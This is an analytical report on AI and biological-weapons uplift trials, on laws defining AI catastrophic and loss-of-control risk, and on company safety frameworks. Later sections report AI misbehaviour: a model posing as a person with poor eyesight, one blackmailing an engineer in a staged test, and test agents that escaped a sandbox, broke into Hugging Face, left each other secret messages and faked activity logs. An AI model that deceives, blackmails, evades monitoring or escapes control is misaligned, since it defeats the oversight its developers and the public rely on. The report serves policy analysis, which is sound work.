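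*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

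The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio of these success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was large for its kind but had much less statistical power than its designers had planned, because the tasks proved harder than they expected. They had assumed that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

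Other measures favoured AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis devised after the study and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In growing and maintaining cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Together, the results suggest that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

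Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, advised on aspects of the design. They had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which limits how far anyone could have influenced the result.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some with Beam and others with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, had no statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. The 2024 trials measured a model's uplift over the internet, but this one measured Beam's uplift over a model that was already available. This is a fair way for a company to judge a single release, but if every developer used it, each model could pass while the total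 risk kept growing.

| Trial | People and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams planning an attack on paper | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students, written tasks | Internet only | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups writing acquisition plans | Internet only | Scores 2.53 times as high |
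| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices, problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices, laboratory tasks | Internet only | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection, 2026 | Small group of novices, planning on paper | Another AI model | Not significant |

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The two February trials used similar models and similar kinds of people, so their results probably differed because the tasks did. Experts write most biology tests, using technical language and supplying all the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and judge the model's reply. Novices underused the models even on written tests, where Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

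Active Site's participants had the same trouble. Four in ten of those with access to AI never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. The heaviest users did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to see AI as less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model, which suggests some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

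Transcripts of the participants' conversations suggest that bad advice from the models was part of the obstacle. Many people had instead concluded that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, was protecting the public. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had often given wrong advice. For assembling DNA, for example, they recommended the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 did better on the same problems. If bad advice was much of the obstacle, it will shrink as models improve, whereas a lack of manual skill would remain.

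Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio co-authors go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The cell-growing results give this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI mastered a task that specialists had thought difficult to learn without a mentor. The rest of the trial supports it less, because more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core sequence. SecureBio also wrote the virology test and contributed to the trial by Zhang and colleagues, so several of the more worrying findings come from one organisation and need outside confirmation.

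The two kinds of study also measure success differently. A model that is excellent at half the questions on a test gets a good score, but making a virus requires every step to work. AI helped people grow cells but gave them little help with assembling DNA, and that step limited their success at the whole sequence. Models can therefore improve on tests for years with little effect on final success, then have a large effect once they become reliable at the hardest step.

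Laboratory trials also have limits. Active Site made the work easier than a real attempt. It provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But a determined group might have more than eight weeks, better training in using AI, or a member who had studied biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, considers how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

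### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, had already tried to estimate the risk of an actual attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for GovAI. The report considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, how many of those the authorities would catch, how often the virus would spread, and how many people would then die.

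He then supposes that, in a randomised trial, a future AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and that experts judge the attack plans it helps to write satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, his estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with millions.

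Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median answers also began at 2,000 deaths a year but rose only to 8,000. These estimates are extremely uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and there is no historical record for checking how many people would attempt an attack. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. One is that AI roughly doubles the share of graduates who try, as well as raising the number who could succeed. Without that doubling, the estimated increase would be smaller.

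Righetti's figure of 14,000 is conditional, and the Active Site trial gave no sign that the models of mid-2025 met the condition. The trial also puzzled specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They evidently believed that much of what prevents outbreaks lies outside the laboratory.

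Developers' own ratings have grown less reassuring since. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Righetti quotes the company using the same phrase earlier that year, and the claim is hard to confirm or refute when models stay "on the cusp" for months. In early 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same level of protection as Opus 4 and said it was unsure how gains on an evaluation would translate to the real world. During its tests, models could design DNA that would assemble correctly or DNA that would get past the screening of DNA orders, but none reliably did both.

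By September Anthropic had also withdrawn its assurance that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It wrote that tests had clearly shown this for its 2025 models, but that it could not say the same of its current ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus from synthetic DNA. Many participants lacked accurate guidance in 2025, but a model's ability to provide it does not prove that a novice could follow it.

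### What Anthropic found on its own service

Trials measure what people could do with a model, not what anyone is attempting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that the company considered worrying. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had disclosed such evidence before.

- A platform serving dozens of life scientists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service, passed on a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the platform's developers later sent such questions to a competitor's model.
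- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
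- Two researchers on state-backed programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, for purposes they described largely as medical. One told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. The filters mostly let this work through, since Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked institutions are evading its controls to do research with both peaceful and military uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats". In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

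Press accounts varied in how much of this they kept. The Axios article *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted the caveat and described uses that "could support" weapons development. The Semafor article *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) described an admission that "threat actors" had used the models to try to develop bioweapons. Anthropic is partly responsible for the stronger reading, because it placed the cases under the heading of biological misuse in a report about threat actors.

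The disclosure shows that trained scientists will break the rules to use these models, and that filters can push some dangerous work onto weaker systems. The 2023 warnings centred on a malicious novice whom a chatbot coaches towards a weapon, and the disclosure contains no such case. That is only weak reassurance, because such a person might use another company's model or escape notice. Outsiders also cannot check the cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of countries, institutions and some of the agents. It had reasons to withhold them, but it also has a commercial interest in the remedy it recommends, reserving advanced biological abilities for customers it has vetted.

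### Three verdicts

Nobody had good public evidence in 2023 that chatbots brought non-experts closer to a biological weapon than a search engine did. The MIT researchers drew far too strong a conclusion from a one-hour exercise with no control group, and policy papers made matters worse by citing it as though it had tested the point. Amodei's testimony was more careful about existing models, but Anthropic published nothing that would let others check it. The concern about future models had a sounder basis, because models were improving fast and knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help an attacker. That was a good reason to pay for proper trials and prepare safeguards, but it didn't justify describing the danger as established.

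Forecasts about later models have been more accurate, at least as measured by written tests. In 2023, Amodei expected that within two to three years models might fill in the steps they still got wrong. By 2025 they were beating most virologists at troubleshooting and making novices several times more accurate on written problems. These results contradict the sceptics' belief that a chatbot would remain just a slower way to find what is already in a library.

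In Active Site's laboratory trial, however, specialists expected AI to more than double novices' success, and it did not. But the trial took place at the very beginning of the period Amodei's forecast covered, with models that often gave bad advice, so we cannot infer from it how people would do with the models of late 2026. Amodei's warning of a substantial risk also assumed that developers would add no safeguards, and several then added them. His forecast was right about the direction of progress, but its claim about practical help towards an attack is still unproven.

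It is harder to say whether the real-world risk has risen, because biological attacks are so rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. Most people with the skill to carry out an attack do not want to. A few years without an attack would prove little either way, because on Righetti's figures even a sevenfold rise in risk would leave a 99% chance of avoiding an epidemic of this kind in any given year.

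Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. The 70% includes both those who thought AI already raised the risk and those who only expected it to. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, which fits both the laboratory results and Anthropic's cases. The risk has probably risen, mainly from people who already have some training, but no one has a reliable measure of how much.

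## Did legal definitions written for weapons carry autonomy risks with them?

Lawmakers were already writing the danger of AI-assisted weapons into legal definitions while researchers were testing whether chatbots help people make them. Most of these definitions did not start with weapons and later expand to cover AI systems that escape human control, as they should have if the stepping-stone claim is right. The first important American definition included evasion of human control alongside weapons from the start, and a federal proposal that initially covered only weapons and cyberattacks was never expanded. Drafters did borrow the idea of catastrophe as a single huge event from the weapons case, and the harm from a runaway AI agent may not fit that description.

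### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its key term is "dual-use foundation model". This means a large, broadly trained model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to become so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

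- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The definition introduces its list of dangers with "such as", so a model could also qualify through a danger not on the list. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A developer could not exempt a model by adding safeguards, because the definition depends on what the model can do without them.

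The definition included the autonomy clause from the first day, so the clause cannot have grown out of it, which counts against the stepping-stone claim. A defender can still argue that alarm about weapons helped to produce the order and that the autonomy clause benefited. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics in 2023 that the order's wording cannot confirm.

Weapons did get more attention in the rest of the order. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to work on tests for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as its examples. It also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biology models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold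 would have missed them. Autonomy had no threshold of its own, and it is hard to see how anyone could have set one, because no particular kind of training data identifies a model likely to evade control.

The reporting duty did cover autonomy risks. Until the standards agency issued its guidance, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Companies that had not run these tests had no results to share. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

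### Two approaches in Congress

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. In their covering letter, which Reed also published, the senators wanted developers to guard against "four extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The opening of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* gives the same four as its examples. Loss of control is not among them, although the senators presented the plan in their letter as a way to add to work on other risks, not replace it.

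MIRI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, noticed the gap within weeks. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked the senators to go beyond misuse and cover the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could be catastrophic even when users meant well. In its full comments, MIRI (2024) still welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to deal directly with extreme risks.

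In December 2024 the senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes the bill as dealing "exclusively" with CBRN and cyber threats. So the proposal was still limited to the senators' original list of weapons threats eight months later, despite a direct request to widen it. This is only one case, and a law already in force might have been easier to extend than a bill. But the stepping-stone claim fails the closest thing to a clean test of it in federal drafting.

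Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a very different approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, which defines loss of control separately. Blumenthal had raised that fear when he opened the Senate hearing of July 2023 by describing a machine out of control. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system acting against its operators' instructions, altering its own safety constraints without permission or subverting attempts to shut it down. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage. The bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. It also covers hostile states and terrorists turning AI into a weapon, but its definition of loss of control does not depend on that part.

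Neither bill became law, and in the autumn of 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The 2024 senators kept to weapons but got no further than Hawley and Blumenthal did. That weakens the argument that starting with weapons is politically easier, though two failures are weak evidence because Congress passes so few technology bills.

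### California tries twice, and New York follows

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The term included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and any use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties. The autonomy clause covered a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause covered other harms of similar gravity.

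The autonomy clause covers unsupervised crime and does not mention escape. If a user told an agent to steal and then left it alone, and it took $600 million, the clause would probably apply even though the agent did what its user wanted. An agent that escaped its developer's network and damaged nothing would not have caused critical harm, though the developer might have had to report it as a safety incident.

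Supporters of SB 1047 justified it by citing both weapons and loss of control. In its findings, the legislature warned that AI without proper human controls could help create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill, instead recommended it as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after a bitter campaign, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a lighter bill the next year.

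Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

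- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both the minimum harm and one of the three dangers, so it excludes an escape that threatens little damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful guide, lists the minimum harm as a fourth item beside the three dangers, as if any one of the four were enough.

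SB 53 comes closest to the statute that would best support the stepping-stone claim, because it lists escape from control alongside CBRN weapons and attaches the same duties to both. Its drafting history supports the claim less, because the argument about escape could have stood without the argument about weapons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gave legislators separate evidence for each danger. For weapons, it cited the MIT classroom exercise and the drug-discovery experiment, and it took the classroom exercise to suggest "significant biosecurity risks" without mentioning that the exercise had no control group. For loss of control, it described AI systems misbehaving in tests. GPT-4, for instance, claimed to be a person with poor eyesight while trying to hire a worker, and an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer in a staged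 scenario.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits the California law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had started from SB 1047. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a CBRN weapon or through an AI model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along Californian lines. The rewritten act largely adopts SB 53's definitions, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New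 York's law therefore took evasion of control from California's, along with the billion-dollar minimum already attached to it.

### Europe's version

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models together in its preamble. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for assessing such risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

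For each danger, a signatory has to test the model, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk exceeds that level, and then report to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include a model copying its own weights out of the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. On paper, this is the strongest autonomy provision in force among the texts covered here. The Commission's power to fine these companies under the act dates only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it works.

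| Text | What it covers under autonomy | Harm required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Evading human control by deception | No minimum | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Romney-Reed framework and bill (2024) | Nothing in the sponsors' list of risks | – | Congress did not pass it |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Mass casualties or $500 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
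| SB 53 (2025) | Evading control; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No minimum | Voluntary, but linked to binding law |
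| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Disobeying instructions, resisting shutdown and similar conduct | No minimum | Congress has not passed it |

### What the drafters borrowed from weapons

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is broadly suited to weapons attacks. Several parts of it address questions that investigators would face if an attacker killed many people with a pathogen, such as how much the attacker's chatbot helped. Some of these parts make little sense for an AI system acting alone.

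The clearest borrowing is SB 53's rule about public information, which excludes a risk if it comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. This rule puts the idea of uplift into legal language, and it is sensible for weapons. It is irrelevant to an agent that breaks out of a network, because that danger comes from what the agent does, not what it tells anyone. The committee nevertheless used the same reasoning to justify including all three dangers in the statute. An expert panel Newsom convened after his veto had recommended looking at "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee replied that each danger used to require expert knowledge. That is true of making a weapon and mounting a large cyberattack, but human experts were never needed for a model to evade its developer. The committee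 had to add another reason, that models can now act with little or no human prompting.

The material contribution test also comes from cases where a person does the harm and the model assists. Without such a test, a developer would be responsible for every attacker who had asked its chatbot a chemistry question. The test is easy to meet when the model itself does the damage. It would become difficult only if agents from several companies acted together and nobody could tell which had contributed materially.

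SB 53's high thresholds, including the billion-dollar floor, can't fairly be blamed entirely on thinking about weapons. In SB 1047, the weapons clause mentioned only mass casualties, and the $500 million figure belonged to the clauses on cyberattacks and unsupervised crime. SB 53 applied the same minimums for deaths and damage to every category. Its drafters were still adjusting them in 2025, when an earlier version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed had set the casualty minimum at 100 deaths. High minimums also help assure companies that a law covers only disasters, so legislators might have chosen them to placate the industry even if they had never heard of bioweapons.

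The single-incident requirement probably weakens the autonomy clause the most. It fits a bomb, which goes off once, but an escaped agent can do moderate damage in many places, and the total may be enormous even though no single loss is.

### A worked example: three losses of $400 million

Suppose an agent running on a frontier model gets out of its developer's network. Over the next two months it breaks into three unrelated companies and destroys $400 million of property at each, without hurting anyone.

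The agent has evaded its developer's control and carried out unsupervised cyberattacks, two of the dangers SB 53 lists. The damage totals $1.2 billion, which is above the law's $1 billion threshold, but each loss alone is less than half the threshold. The case therefore meets the threshold only if the three losses count as one incident, and the California Legislature did not define "incident".

The developer would argue that there were three victims, three break-ins and three dates. It could add that SB 1047 used the phrase "series of cyberattacks", which shows that California's legislators knew how to count attacks together when they intended to. The state would answer that the relevant conduct is evading control, which happened once, and that all the damage arose from that one escape. It could also cite a clause near the end of SB 53 under which courts must interpret the act liberally in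 line with its purposes.

Courts have struggled with this kind of question before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether two aircraft made one insured event or two, and juries gave different answers for different insurers because their policies were worded differently. In the AI example, the developer probably has the better argument if the break-ins were separate operations weeks apart. The state's case would be stronger if the agent had hit all three companies at once through the same software flaw. Any part of the $400 million that came from a fall in a victim's share price does not count, because SB 53 excludes the lost value of equity.

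SB 53 uses a different definition for its reporting rule. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the law defines four kinds of incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Only if the three losses count as a single incident |
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt, even if the agent copied its own weights |
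| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No, for the same reason |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Perhaps, depending on how the agent got out |

Deception is the only route to a required report that involves neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage. If the agent faked its activity logs to hide the escape, the developer would very likely have to report it. If the agent escaped through a security gap that was already open, there may be no deception and so no duty to report. Oddly, an agent could destroy $1.2 billion of property without triggering a report, but if it escaped and caused one broken wrist, the developer would have to report it.

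The third row of that table surely covers too little. Some of the narrowing came late. The committee records that amendments to address opponents' concerns limited certain kinds of incident to those that had actually caused harm. The act's whistleblower chapter still uses a wider test, under which tampering with model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it damages property, even if it injures nobody.

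### Do the autonomy clauses have any effect?

A defender of SB 53 can reply that the law requires developers to manage foreseeable catastrophic risks before anything goes wrong, as well as to file reports. In the example, the first $400 million loss would be good evidence that a billion-dollar loss was foreseeable, and the developer would have to manage that risk whether or not it had to file a report with the state.

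Listing a risk in the definition creates enforceable duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it checks them. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments. Since the definition includes evasion of control, a framework that ignored it would be hard to defend. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

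The bill also includes a requirement for autonomy risks that it doesn't include for weapons. A company's framework must cover risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. The committee explained that the most serious risks may arise well before release. That reasoning comes from worries about deceptive AI, and legislators concerned only with terrorists using chatbots would have had less reason to regulate internal use.

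However, these duties depend heavily on the company. The committee described the bill as asking developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, without setting any standard. A developer that writes a vague framework has little to violate. The summaries about internal use are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain serious analysis. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom worked on the expert report behind the law, defend it as a way of producing evidence for later policy, but it can only do that if the evidence reaches somebody able to act on it.

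In the summer of 2026, in a case much like the example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 August an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

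The deception clause in California's AI law applies even when no one is injured. It exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore not quite right that companies must report only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, or that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, investigators from METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a good deal like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring.

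On the wording alone, the case for a report was stronger than the state suggested, although OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. The official also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. Still, the one clause that might apply has little effect if regulators and reporters both overlook it.

SB 1047 would have handled the case better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of the controls around a model. An incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the hack, and its text supports that view. SB 1047 also listed weapons first, so starting with weapons did not make the weakness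 of SB 53's reporting rule inevitable.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November 2026, relying on older law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, a working duty to report loss of control would have brought the state reports of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

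SB 53 makes companies think and write about loss of control, but it has done little to inform the state when control fails. Even OpenAI wanted the law to go further and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch".

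The resulting proposals came out in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting and a state power to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. It also recommends a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, a danger that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not name.

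## Did company safety rules built around weapons extend to autonomy?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included autonomy in the first versions of their safety frameworks, rather than extending weapons rules to cover it later. But Anthropic and OpenAI first activated stronger safeguards in response to biological risks, and both learned from that how to run such a policy. Autonomy now has thresholds, tests and long published reports, but companies have promised much less about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. California can penalise a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework requires.

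### The first versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the biosafety levels that tell American laboratories how carefully to handle a pathogen. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic named bioweapons as its first area of evaluation, but the written rule was more concrete about autonomy. The company listed sample tasks and said that a 50% success rate on them would count as an early sign of self-replication.

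OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and rated models' risk from low to critical for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.

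| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Catastrophic misuse, chiefly bioweapons; self-replication | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research |
| Early tests | Experts probing for biological knowledge; sample autonomy tasks | A biology trial with 100 people; outside tests for self-replication | Self-replication, hacking, persuasion and deception |
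| First warning or trigger | Biology (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | Biology (ChatGPT agent, July 2025) | Cyberattacks (Gemini 2.5 Pro), then CBRN weapons (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), both in 2025 |

The tests for autonomy did not develop from the weapons tests either. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and Google DeepMind's researchers published their tests two months before the company had a safety framework. At these three companies, the thresholds for weapons and autonomy have a common origin.

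### Why biology took effect first

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as a precaution. OpenAI applied its strongest biological safeguards so far to ChatGPT agent, even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Google DeepMind responded to its cyber warning by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

One reason is that models could give advice before they could do much on their own. Language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, according to Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They later gained the ability to use computers and take many steps without help.

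The companies also changed their autonomy thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that self-replication, at the level it had first chosen, did not require ASL-3 protections. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model that reached that level would instead prompt further tests and faster preparation, without automatic safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among the dangers it tracked, but moved self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards to a list of research topics. That year Google DeepMind replaced its self-replication level with levels for AI research and for the reasoning a model would need to deceive its overseers.

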